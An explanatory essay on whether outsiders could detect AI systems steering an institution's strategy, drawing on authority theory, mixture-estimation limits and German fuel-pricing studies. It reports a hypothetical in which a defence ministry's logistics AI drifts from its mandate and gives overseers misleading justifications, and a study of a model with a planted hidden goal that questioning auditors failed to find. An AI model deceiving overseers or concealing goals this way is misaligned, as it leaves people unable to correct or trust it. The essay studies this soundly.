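# Could outsiders detect that an institution's strategy is being steered by its AI systems?

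## What it means for AI systems to steer an institution

An institution is any organisation that makes decisions in its own name, such as a company, ministry, investment fund or court. These organisations increasingly ask AI systems for research, forecasts, drafts and recommendations, and people then sign the decisions. If those people mostly approve what an AI system proposes, its output may in effect set the institution's strategy, meaning its goals, priorities and large commitments rather than its routine operations. Insiders can look at the drafts and ask who wrote them, but outsiders see only what the institution does and publishes. Outsiders include most journalists, rivals and researchers, and any regulator without special access.

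Suppose a country with a long, low shoreline has a Coastal Defence Agency that publishes its decisions four times a year, each with two pages of reasons, a date and the director's signature. One spring, the agency announces that it will stop rebuilding the sea walls on the eastern shore and spend the money on moving four villages inland. This decision is strategic because it trades one goal for another and would be hard to reverse.

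### Four routes to one announcement

The agency's engineers and economists might have studied the erosion surveys, argued for a month and chosen retreat, with no AI system involved. Or they might have done that and then asked a language model to write up their conclusion. In that case people still made the choice, even though the model wrote every sentence of the two pages.

An AI system may instead have read the surveys, compared six options and recommended retreat, and the staff may have skimmed the summary, found nothing wrong and sent it up for signature. This is ratification, meaning human approval of an AI recommendation without an independent judgement of it. Finally, the agency's board might have given the system power to allocate the coastal budget within limits. In that case, the announcement describes a choice that no person made, and the signature is a formality.

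Similar arrangements exist in ordinary workplaces. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from workplace AI, found clinical systems that suggested diagnoses while clinicians kept the decision, and automated underwriting systems that approved or refused applications while staff explained the outcome to customers. It also found systems that acted as managers, which it identified by whether the institution expected people to follow the output and required anyone who departed from it to justify doing so. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It contrasts aaarrangement in which staff may challenge a system's recommendations and a human manager makes the final decision with one in which the same recommendations become work assignments by default and employees must give reasons for departing from them.

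The same software can therefore be used in either arrangement, and an outsider who learned which AI product the coastal agency had licensed would still not know which arrangement it used. These workplace cases mostly concern routine operations, where decisions are frequent and small. Strategic decisions are rarer and usually debated more, so the question of who must justify a departure applies to them better than any estimate of how often people defer.

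### The right to decide and the power to decide

The director's signature establishes who had the right to make the decision, but not who controlled it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) called the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Their opening example is a chain of approvals in which shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp projects from the divisions.

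Aghion and Tirole showed, with a formal model, that a superior who can overrule a subordinate can sensibly choose not to. The coastal director, for example, has several options, knows that at least one would be a disaster, and cannot tell which. Choosing blindly is dangerous, and doing nothing achieves nothing. Her adviser has studied the options and recommends one. It may not be the one she would pick if she knew everything, but as long as their aims are not too opposed, it will probably do her some good, so she approves it. The adviser then has real authority without any formal authority, and she regains real authority only by informing herself.

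Aghion and Tirole also identified conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. A superior with too many matters to supervise has little time to learn about each, so she endorses many proposals that are not the best for her. Urgency has the same effect, as does splitting oversight among several superiors who must agree before they intervene. An agency that adopts AI because its staff cannot keep up with their reading already meets the first condition, and a system that produces proposals faster than people can study them will add to the overload.

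The theory of real authority assumes that the subordinate is a person with a career and a dislike of effort. Half of it concerns how to keep that person motivated, since a superior who interferes too much discourages initiative. Software doesn't need motivating, but the rest of the theory still applies, because it requires only that the adviser know more than the superior and sometimes rank the options differently. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, explicitly applies it to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers still give final approval. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that what matters is whether the person reviewing the output has the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest it.

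### Steering, and why it differs from use

AI systems steer an institution to the degree that its choices would have been different if their output had been different, all else equal. In the coastal agency's case, the question is whether it would have announced higher walls if the system had recommended them. Nobody can rerun that spring's decision, but researchers can run the experiment on smaller ones.

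In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial from the AI developer Anthropic, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) to analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and participants did not know about the coin. On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. The coin flip therefore changed the chance of a participant choosing a given option by 72 percentage points, from 14% to 86%, which is steering in the counterfactual sense.

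The final policy recommendation is the part of the trial closest to strategy, and the evidence of direct steering is weakest there. The effect was much smaller, at 17 points, and the data do not rule out zero (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer, so the agent may have influenced the recommendations through those earlier decisions. The trial was a single exercise, and a board that argues over a sea wall for months could behave differently.

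A steered decision can match the human baseline, which is what the institution would decide in the same circumstances without its AI systems. Suppose the coastal agency's staff would also have chosen retreat on their own. The system recommended retreat and the director signed, but she would have signed a recommendation for higher walls just as readily. The agency is then completely steered, even though its staff would have reached the same decision. Anyone who looks only for strange decisions will miss this steering.

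Whether an institution uses AI is a much easier question than whether AI steers it. An agency that has a language model write up its staff's conclusions uses AI heavily but isn't steered by it. If an agency's director reads one AI-generated ranking a year and always follows it, AI is steering the agency even though the agency hardly uses it.

Figures on AI use can mislead in either direction. *Atria Dawn* (2026) studied AI-assisted projects with 56 participants and found that AI proposed 55.4% of the methods and parameters but only 16.9% of the goals, and made the final choice in fewer than one decision in ten. Even among the 151 tasks that participants called infeasible without AI, people selected the final goal in 144. This may be strong evidence that people controlled the goals, but the category "AI proposes, human selects" includes both considered choices and simple approval of what the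 AI proposed. It would also include the analysts in the Anthropic trial, who selected every option themselves.

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems also use AI heavily but leave major decisions to people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company merges into its codebase. Decision-making is the function such companies have handed over least, and people still set the higher-level directions and hold the consequential go/no-go decisions. Pistillo and colleagues expect this to change soon. Citing Aghion and Tirole, they also note that formal human authorisation may not guarantee a human decision. Most of the public evidence that people remain in charge of strategy at these companies concerns formal authority.

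### Steering by the system and steering through it

Suppose now that the agency did follow its system's recommendation, and that the system leaned towards retreat because the director had written a standing instruction to favour relocation. The staff who ratified the recommendation were in effect following the director, so this is steering through the AI. In steering by the AI, nobody chose the direction. It might come from an accident of training, or from a target such as "lowest cost per household" that the system pursued further than anyone intended. Both count as steering because the agency's choice depends on the system's output. They differ in whether that output would have changed if a particular person had wanted something else.

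That person may work for the vendor. Park describes three levels of control over a commercial system: the vendor shapes it in training, the customer sets prompts and workflows, and individual users ask the questions. The customer can change the system's recommendations only within the range that the vendor's training permits. To test this, Park gave business dilemmas to versions of a Meta model from before and after alignment, the training that fits a model to its vendor's chosen values. The aligned version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. Alignment also shifted the priority the model gave to different stakeholders. Because the test put scenarios to models and did not study institutions, it shows how a vendor could influence an institution's strategy but not how much this has happened.

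A vendor may have this kind of influence without intending to. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, discusses deliberate influence, in which someone trains a model to advance a particular actor's interests whenever it can. It names AI developers and the executive branch of government as actors who might want such a model. The model would work through small choices, such as which option to list first or which facts to include in a memo. The commentary argues from incentives and offers no confirmed case in government, but it cites an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Auditors found the goal only when they had the model's weights (its internal parameters) and training data. The team that could only question the model failed to find it, and outsiders to the coastal agency usually cannot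 even question the agency's model.

The question of who is in control therefore has no single answer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and treats it as always relative to who holds it and at what level. The coastal director may control the goal of keeping people safe while a system decides which villages move. Her staff may have lost control over the choice of villages even if she has kept it.

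### What more evidence cannot settle

An investigator trying to determine which of these explanations is true faces what economists and statisticians call an identification problem. Even an unlimited amount of the available kind of data might not be enough to single one out.

A neighbour's lamp comes on at seven every evening because either the neighbour or a plug-in timer switches it on. If the neighbour is punctual, the two explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict exactly the same observations. Someone who watches from the street for a thousand evenings can tell no more about which is right than someone who watches for ten. The equivalence holds only for what is visible from the street on ordinary evenings. Looking inside the room would end it, and so might a one-hour power cut, after which a mechanical timer would run an hour late.

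Outsiders see the coastal agency's decision, the reasons given, the date and the signature. A director who judged the options herself and one who ratified the AI's recommendation could have issued the same two pages. The reasons help less than one might expect in telling these cases apart. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. People who have deferred can sincerely explain a decision without mentioning its main influence.

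The hardest version of the problem is institutional compromise, a hypothetical scenario in *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026). The study, based partly on expert interviews, examines whether public information could reveal AI systems operating outside human control. Bollinger and colleagues know of no confirmed incident of institutional compromise, but they argue that today's AI systems already have the capabilities it requires.

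A defence ministry hires a vendor whose AI system runs logistics and resource allocation across the ministry's supply chains. The system has authorised access to inventories, procurement, transport and budgets, so there is no break-in to discover. Under pressure to deploy quickly, the ministry does little testing. The system optimises hard for efficiency, reroutes supplies according to its own threat assessments, and starts to make purchases that deviate from the commanders' intentions. When its overseers ask about this, it gives justifications that satisfy them and obscure how much it is deciding alone. Over six months, the ministry's operations adapt to the system's output until overriding it would disrupt them. The ministry discovers the problem only in combat, when forward positions run short of supplies.

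In this story, nobody tells the system to depart from its mandate, and the overseers keep their formal authority. Bollinger and colleagues list traces that such drift might leave in public records, such as purchases concentrated among fewer suppliers and budgets that diverge from stated strategy. A ministry whose human planners had changed their minds could leave the same traces. In their view, only someone inside the institution can tell whether the system's recommendations depart from what the commanders intended.

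## Checking whether the outside record could answer the question

An investigator can calculate in an afternoon whether the Coastal Defence Agency's announcements could show that an AI system steers it, before spending years collecting them. The investigator writes down how often each choice should occur under each explanation of the agency's strategy, checks whether those rates differ, and works out how many decisions it would take to detect the difference.

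### A formula for shared control

Let x stand for one kind of circumstance, such as an eroding stretch of shore with a few dozen houses behind it. Outsiders can count how often the agency picks each option d in such cases, and this frequency is P(d|x). The human baseline, h(d|x), is how often the agency would pick d without its AI system. The system's own choice rule, a(d|x), is how often it recommends d. This is a frequency because language models generate their answers partly at random, so the same documents can produce different recommendations on different runs.

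Suppose the system settles a share w of these decisions and the staff settle the rest. Then, for every option,

P = (1 − w)h + wa.

The share of decisions that the system settles, w, ranges from zero, where the staff decide everything, to 100%, where the director ratifies whatever the system recommends. It measures steering because a different recommendation would have changed the choice in those decisions.

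Outsiders know P, and they can estimate a if they find out which system the agency uses and run it on the same papers. They want to know w, but they don't know h, because nobody has watched the agency make the same decisions without its system. With both w and h unknown, they can't solve the equation for w.

If h is unknown, w = 0 fits any record of choices, because the agency's staff might have made the same choices unaided. The record does set an upper limit on w. The probability that staff choose an option cannot be negative, so the system's contribution, wa, cannot exceed P for any option. Therefore w cannot exceed the smallest value of P/a among the options the system recommends.

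Suppose the agency has two options, retreat and higher walls. The system recommends retreat 90% of the time, and the agency chooses it 45% of the time. Dividing the agency's rate by the system's gives an upper limit on the share of decisions the system settles. For retreat the limit is 0.45/0.90, or 50%. For walls it is 0.55/0.10, or 550%, which rules out nothing because a share can't exceed 100%. The system could therefore settle anywhere from none to half of the decisions, and each value in that range requires a different assumption about how often the staff would choose retreat on their own.

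| How often staff alone would choose retreat | Share of decisions the system settles (w) |
|---|---|
| Never | 50% |
| 15% | 40% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 40% | 10% |
| 45% | 0% |

If the investigator knows that the staff's own rate is 30%, they can calculate w exactly. The system's rate is 60 points above the staff's and the agency's is 15 points above it, so w = 0.15/0.60 = 25%. If the investigator knows only that the staff's rate is between 20% and 40%, w could be anywhere from 10% to 36%. If the staff's rate were 60%, no value of w would fit, because the staff and the system would both favour retreat more than the agency does. Something outside the formula, such as a minister who dislikes relocation, would have to be influencing the decisions.

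Now suppose that the staff, left alone, would choose retreat 90% of the time, as the system does. The agency then chooses retreat 90% of the time whatever w is, so a thousand more decisions would not help outsiders estimate w.

Without a baseline, the record can rule out steering but can't establish it. If the system regularly recommends an option that the agency never takes, the ceiling on the share of decisions that system settles falls to zero. If the agency follows its system every time, the ceiling is 100% but the floor is still zero, so the range is widest for the institutions an investigator would suspect most. Even a low ceiling clears the agency only of steering by the system the investigator tested, with the instructions the investigator gave it.

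*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) discusses an application of the same equation in nuclear safeguards. An inspector can measure in a laboratory the energies that caesium-137 gives off, but does not know the background radiation at the site. The detector there records a mixture of the two, and the inspector wants to know the caesium's share. Data from the laboratory and the site determine only the largest share it could have, a result the paper credits to Blanchard and others (2010). An AI system that outsiders can run themselves is like the caesium, and the institution's staff are like the background.

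The ceiling equals the true share if the known source produces something that the unknown source never does. For the coastal agency, this would be an option that the system sometimes recommends and that staff would never choose unaided. Such options may exist, but a director would have to be willing to sign them even though no official would pick them. The record cannot confirm that an option qualifies. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) points out that conditions of this kind concern components that nobody observes separately, so they are assumptions that the data do not directly test.

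Zhu and colleagues prove that the missing baseline isn't needed if we know, for one kind of observation, what fraction came from the known source. If internal records showed that the system had settled half of the retreat decisions, we could calculate w as half of the 50% ceiling, or 25%, without knowing how staff would have behaved. A system outage might reveal h more directly.

### How many decisions it would take

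*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of proofs about what AI and its observers cannot do, separates problems that no amount of data can solve from those in which an observer has not yet seen enough. When an agency's staff and its AI system make the same choices, the problem is of the first kind. If their choices differ and the investigator knows both h and a, further observation will eventually reveal w.

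How long outsiders need to watch depends on how far apart the two explanations' predictions are, which is usually measured by total variation distance. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two explanations give each possible observation. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if nothing that can happen under one explanation can happen under the other.

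*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) uses total variation distance (TV) to explain the limits of software that tries to tell AI-written text from human writing. If two explanations are equally likely beforehand, the best possible test between them has an average error rate of ½(1 − TV). A better algorithm can approach that limit but cannot beat it, because the limit depends on how much the evidence expected under each explanation overlaps.

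By the mixture formula, P − h = w(a − h), so the distance between a steered agency and an unsteered one is w times the distance between the system and the staff. In the coastal example, that is 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. The best possible test on a single decision would therefore be wrong 42.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Steering is hard to detect whenever it is light or the system and the staff mostly agree.

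More samples provide more evidence, though. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that if human and machine text differ at all, the total variation distance between sets of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sets grow. The same mathematics applies to decisions, but institutions make few strategic decisions, which limits the evidence available.

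Suppose the staff alone would choose retreat 50% of the time, and the investigator wants to know whether the system has raised that to 60%. The investigator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing a real shift. A formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook written with factory defects in mind, gives the number of decisions needed:

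N = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 265.

Here 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risks, and 0.1 is the shift. A small correction that NIST also describes raises the total from 265 to about 275. The coastal agency makes four strategic decisions a year, so even 265 would take about 66 years.

Larger shifts take fewer decisions to detect. Telling 30% from 45%, as in the earlier example, takes about 110 decisions, or 27 years. With a decade's 40 decisions and the same error rates, the investigator could tell a rate of 50% from one of about 74%. If the system recommends retreat 90% of the time, it would have to determine about three in five decisions to produce a shift that large. The investigator would probably miss a smaller shift, even though they know the human baseline exactly in this example.

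These figures are optimistic because they assume independent decisions and comparable circumstances. Once the agency has moved four villages inland, it has relocation staff, contracts and a precedent, all of which can influence its next decision. Forty linked decisions therefore provide less information than forty independent ones. The agency's AI system also won't stay the same for a decade, let alone 66 years. Schnell describes a detector of AI text as facing "two moving families", because AI models change and people adapt to them, and the same is true of a and h.

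Light use of AI is hard to detect even in chess, where the conditions for detecting it are much better. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) reports simulations of a player who cheats by consulting a chess engine only in the hardest positions. Over a 40-game match, the test had essentially no power to catch a player who used the engine for up to five moves a game, or about one in eight. Its power was 15% at eight moves a game, 79% at twelve and 100% at twenty. A match of that length contains roughly 1,600 of the player's moves, and the coastal agency would need 400 years to make that many decisions. The tester can also use a strong engine to judge each move, but no engine can score a decision such as relocating a village.

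An investigator can get more data by studying smaller decisions. The agency may approve hundreds of repair contracts a year, so a pattern could emerge within months. But that pattern would show who controls operations, and a director who lets an AI system choose contractors may still decide herself which villages to move. It may be better to record each strategic decision in more detail. A budget with forty lines contains more information than the word "retreat", and adding detail can never make the best possible test worse.

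### Why people and AI systems choose alike

All these calculations depend on a gap between h and a, which is likely to be small. Language models learn from human writing, including official reports and the reasons governments gave for past decisions. A vendor may train a system further on the client's own files. The better the system learns how the agency has made decisions, the less its recommendations will differ from what the staff would have done.

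Shared information has the same effect. Staff and system read the same erosion surveys, cost estimates and forecasts, so they may well draw the same conclusions. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this well, though unintentionally. It describes a group of language-model agents built to imitate the committee that sets US interest rates. Three of the agents played types of committee member derived from real members' records. The agents read economic data, regional business reports and the odds financial markets gave each outcome, then debated and voted.

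The best version matched 15 of the committee's 16 decisions in 2023 and 2024, or about 94%. It ran after the decisions were made, so it cannot have steered them. An outsider who knew only the match rate could have put w for this system anywhere from zero to about 94%, and the true figure was zero. The sample is small, and the underlying model may have seen accounts of some meetings in training, which would inflate the match. Interest rate decisions are also unusually predictable for strategic decisions, with few options and a market that bets on the result. Agreement over the eastern shore would probably be lower, and a gap between h and a would probably be easier to find.

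A decision with one clearly best option provides no evidence about who made it, however important it is. If the walls will collapse within a year and the agency cannot afford new ones, any competent adviser or AI system will recommend retreat. The informative decisions are those with several defensible options, like the ones in Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial.

Finally, staff learn from the systems they use. Professional Go players offer the best evidence, because they choose their own moves in official matches. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) used a superhuman AI system to evaluate more than 5.8 million of their decisions from 1950 to 2021. After superhuman AI arrived, players' decisions improved significantly and they made more novel moves. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti and Donahue, 2025) models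 how an algorithm could encourage such learning by choosing which facts a person considers. If the algorithm gives enough weight to later predictions, it will choose facts that lead to worse predictions at first so that the person can learn which facts matter.

Learning of this kind makes the human baseline ambiguous. The coastal agency "without its AI systems" could mean the agency if someone switched them off tomorrow, or the agency if it had never bought them. Staff who lose access after three years of reading the system's recommendations may keep making much the same decisions it would have recommended. An investigator who uses decisions from before the system arrived as the baseline will count everything the staff have learned from it as steering, while one who uses decisions made during an outage will count none of it. Go players get a clear result from every game, so they can quickly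 learn which of the AI's ideas work. Coastal planners may wait decades to find out, and they could pick up the system's habits without learning whether they are good.

### When the system changes the staff's minds

The formula assumes that each decision is made either by the staff, just as they would have made it without the system, or by the system. Much of AI's influence probably fits neither case, because people talk to a system and then make their own decision, which differs from the one they would have made without it.

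Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured this effect with 1,500 participants and 30 tasks, including investing, forecasting and sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with an AI model before deciding. The model flattered them and gave 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Even so, the chats brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected the chats to push those choices further apart. Participants made quick decisions alone, so a board with months to argue might move less, or more if every member consults the same model.

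Suppose the coastal staff decide every case themselves, but discussing cases with the system raises their rate of choosing retreat from 30% to 45%. The public record would be identical if they instead approved a quarter of the system's recommendations without thinking and ignored the rest, because the rate would rise by the same 15 points. An outsider who reports that "the system settles 25% of decisions" has assumed, without evidence, that the staff sometimes approve recommendations without thinking.

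Asking the staff may not help, because they may underestimate how much AI advice influences them. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who followed ChatGPT's moral advice underestimated its influence on them. In the paper's own experiments on moral decisions, AI recommendations that came with reasons produced about as much conformity as a human majority does.

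A single value of w also doesn't show which decisions the system influences. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) models a person who delegates a case if, given what she can observe about it, she expects the machine to do better on cases of that kind. An agency that delegates this way might settle nine decisions in ten itself and leave the hardest to the system. Its average w would be 10%, but the hardest decision may be the one that sets its strategy.

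The formula also takes the list of options as given. If the system drew up the list and left out a cheap sea wall that the staff would have preferred, w would still be zero as long as the staff chose freely from what remained. Park argues that a system gains real authority by proposing the options, and the formula does not measure this kind of influence.

### What formal proofs add

Several mathematical results limit what anyone can infer about an agent from its behaviour. They concern individual agents or AI systems, so applying them to an institution takes some care.

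Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered an observer who knows what an agent would do in every situation and wants to infer its goal. They split the agent into a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into actions and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner would turn that goal into that behaviour. A coastal agency that keeps choosing retreat may be trying to save money and succeeding, or trying to waste money and failing.

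Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simpler explanation does not solve the problem. When simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the explanation about as simple as before. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as an agent that has no goal and acts as it does regardless. The proof allows any planner, however perverse. People interpret one another successfully because they share assumptions about what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and observation alone cannot supply those assumptions. An investigator therefore needs to state them. For example, a finding that the agency's choices serve its AI system's target better than its legal mandate depends on the assumption that the staff would have pursued the mandate competently.

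Deliberate imitation also limits what outsiders could detect. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that an agent able to draw every distinction another agent draws can reproduce the other's behaviour exactly, in which case no test based on behaviour alone can tell them apart. The proof assumes that the imitation is perfect and that an agent's response depends only on how it perceives the present input, with no memory of earlier ones. Detection would be less hopeless in a real case, because institutions have memory and imitators make mistakes. Even so, a mistake might not expose an imitator, since an honest agent could happen to act the same way.

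A system that imitates the staff perfectly does no harm while the imitation lasts, because the agency decides as it would have done anyway. But if the staff have stopped judging the recommendations for themselves, the agency will follow the system just as closely after an update changes what it recommends. The public record before the update would look the same whether or not the staff were still judging the recommendations.

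Even outsiders who can read an AI system's activity logs may be unable to tell whether it is steering the institution's strategy. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) examine AI agents that carry out several assignments at once. Ordinary logs show each action and what triggered it, but not which assignment authorised it. They prove that different ways of dividing the actions among the assignments can produce the same log, so the system has to record the assignment when it acts. Their result concerns authorisation, and it is usually harder to reconstruct who influenced a decision.

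A crisis might separate explanations that agree in ordinary times, but past behaviour usually gives only a range of possibilities for what an agent will do in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) reaches this conclusion even under generous assumptions: that the agent has an internal model of causes and effects, that this model correctly predicts the results of its decisions in familiar conditions, and that the agent picks whatever it expects to score best on a measure the observer can see.

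Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Two internal models fit everything observers have seen it do, so the record doesn't show which one it uses. If patients start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure, the AI would choose the first treatment under one model (an 80% chance of success against 40%) and the second under the other (80% against 20%). Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that conditions have changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any choice. Relaxing their assumptions, for example by letting the agent pursue a goal that only resembles the one observers can see, widens the range further.

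An institution fits these assumptions less well than a single AI system does, because its members may disagree about causes and want different things. The coastal agency's conduct in calm years is therefore a poor guide to what either its staff or its system would do after a catastrophic flood. However, Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing an agent in several different environments can narrow the range. An investigator who sees four decisions a year may learn more from a few made under unusual conditions than from decades of similar ones.

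## Looking for changes in the speed and timing of decisions

Investigators rarely know what an institution would have chosen without its AI systems, but they know roughly how fast people can work. Speed is therefore a promising signature, meaning observable behavior that is more likely if AI systems steer an institution than if people do.

Speed is good evidence only when decisions come faster or more often than people could manage. If the Coastal Defence Agency starts answering planning objections in three weeks instead of six, it may have bought an AI system, hired two more clerks or appointed a more demanding director. If it answers every objection within two minutes, at any hour, with figures specific to the site, a computer must be producing the answers. Even then, the computer might be applying fixed rules that the staff wrote.

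### Finding pricing software at German petrol stations

Economists have tried to detect AI from the pace of decisions at German petrol stations, which are unusually easy to watch. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to a government unit, which passes the prices on to websites and apps. According to the trade press, AI pricing software became widely available to these stations in 2017. Its suppliers say that it uses rivals' prices, costs, sales and the weather to look for the most profitable price. Stations and suppliers were secretive about who used it, and *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022) notes that information about firms' pricing technology is rarely available.

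Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, therefore inferred from prices which stations had adopted the software. A draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), explains the method in detail and covers 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. For each station, the economists calculated three weekly markers: the number of price changes, their average size, and the time the station took to respond to a rival's price change. They expected the software to make changes more frequent and responses quicker, and thought it could make the changes either larger or smaller.

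They then looked for a structural break in each marker, which is a date after which the series behaves differently. As they did not know the date, they used a Quandt likelihood ratio test, which tries each week in turn. Suppose a station changes its price about six times a day for 50 weeks and about nine times a day for the next 50, with ordinary week-to-week scatter (a standard deviation) of one. For each week, a simple version of the test compares a single average for the whole period with two averages, one before that week and one after. The F-statistic measures how much the second average improves the fit:

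F = (S₁ − S₂) / (S₂ / (n − 2)).

Here S₁ is the sum of squared errors with one average, S₂ is the sum with two, and n is the number of weeks. With a single average of 7.5, S₁ is about 325. Splitting the data at week 50 leaves only the ordinary scatter, so S₂ is about 100 and F is about 220. If the split is at week 25 instead, S₂ is about 250 and F is only 29. The week with the highest F is the best candidate for the break. Some week will always have the highest F, even if only by luck, so that F has to pass a stricter threshold than it would if the week had been chosen in advance.

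A statistically significant break in one marker was weak evidence of adoption, because 13,133 stations (82%) had at least one. The economists therefore classed a station as an adopter only if two markers had their best-candidate breaks within four weeks of each other.

A 2023 article by Clark and Ershov, also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarises the version that the journal accepted. That version dropped the size of price changes as a marker and added two others: how strongly a station's prices responded to crude oil price shocks and to local weather. A station qualified if two of the four markers showed a break within four weeks. About 20% of stations did, and most of the breaks fell in the summer of 2017, around the time suppliers were promoting the software in Germany.

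### What happened to margins

Stations that adopt the software may differ in other ways from those that don't. For example, a well-run station might be more likely both to buy it and to earn good margins. To deal with this, Assad and colleagues used an instrument, something that affects whether a station adopts the software but should have no other effect on its margins. Their instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that had already adopted, because brand headquarters often help their stations pay for new technology.

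Clark and Ershov report that, by this method, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. Assad and colleagues found the increase only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40%, while a notice for a talk by Ershov, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), puts it at 30%. Where every station had adopted, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

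These results suggest that the labels captured a real change in how stations set prices. If the economists had labelled stations at random, margins would probably not have risen only where every competitor had the label. It is harder to show that the change was the adoption of AI.

### What else could have changed the pace

People could have kept up the new pace without software. Among stations with a break in the number of daily price changes, the average rose from six to nine. Among those with a break in response time, the average fell from 64 minutes to 54. Haucap, Heimeshoff and Siekmann note that stations were already changing prices four or five times a day in 2014. The case that stations were using software therefore rests on breaks occurring in two markers together, and at so many stations within the same few months.

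Some markers will break together by chance. If every station had one break in each of three markers, at random times over the 156 weeks, about 15% of stations would have two breaks within four weeks of each other. With four markers, the figure would be about 27%, which is more than the share of stations that the study classed as adopters. In practice, chance would produce fewer matches, because not every marker breaks, and almost 2,900 stations in the draft had no significant break. Even so, the test could wrongly flag a substantial share of non-users. But chance matches would be spread over all three years, and more than half of the draft's adopters had an average break date in the spring or summer of 2017, so something probably did change at many stations then.

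That change need not have been AI. The markers are linked, so a single instruction could cause breaks in two of them. If a station changes its price at random moments and goes from six changes a day to nine, the average wait between a rival's change and its own next one falls by a third, even if nobody is watching the rival. A regional manager who told staff to update prices more often could therefore cause both breaks in the same week.

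A brand's headquarters could do this to hundreds of stations at once by centralising its pricing or installing software that follows simple fixed rules. The instrument doesn't correct this error because the economists built it from the same breaks. A new pricing policy at headquarters would raise the brand's share of supposed adopters and could also raise margins directly.

A government can also change the behaviour of many stations at once. Germany introduced new rules on fuel prices on 1 April 2026. In a joint study, DICE (2026), a competition economics institute in Düsseldorf, compared the two weeks before with the two weeks after. Petrol margins rose by about six cents a litre, and they rose more at smaller chains and independent stations than at large chains. A change in the law can therefore affect some brands much more than others, as a new technology would.

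A station's pricing might also change abruptly because the station is reacting to a neighbour's software. Assad and colleagues considered this in their draft and found many two-station markets in which only one station qualified as an adopter, so this probably doesn't happen routinely.

The best check would be to compare the labels with a list of stations known to use the software, but the economists had no such list. According to *Smoothing splines with some discontinuities* (2026), researchers almost always assess methods for finding breaks on simulated data, because nobody knows the true dates of the breaks in real data. The paper identifies Italian fuel prices as an exception. Italy cut its fuel duty by 25 cents a litre on 22 March 2022 and restored it in two steps by 1 January 2023, so an analyst can check whether a method finds the right dates. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition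 authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software, which would allow a similar check in Germany. For large companies, job advertisements might partly substitute for a census. Adams, Fang and colleagues use them to measure the adoption of AI pricing, and an investigator could see whether a company was recruiting for such work before the pace of its decisions changed.

Wrong labels also affect the margin results. Gutknecht and Liu (2025) show that misclassifying who has adopted something at a given time biases standard estimates of its effects.

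It is also unclear whose software the stations were using, if they used any. A German trade magazine reported in December 2017 that software from a Danish company, a2i Systems, had been available to stations since the summer. The company told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany. Harrington (2024) nevertheless writes that a2i's software "was widely adopted in Germany" and cites their study for its effects. The study only inferred that some stations adopted AI pricing, and price data cannot identify the supplier.

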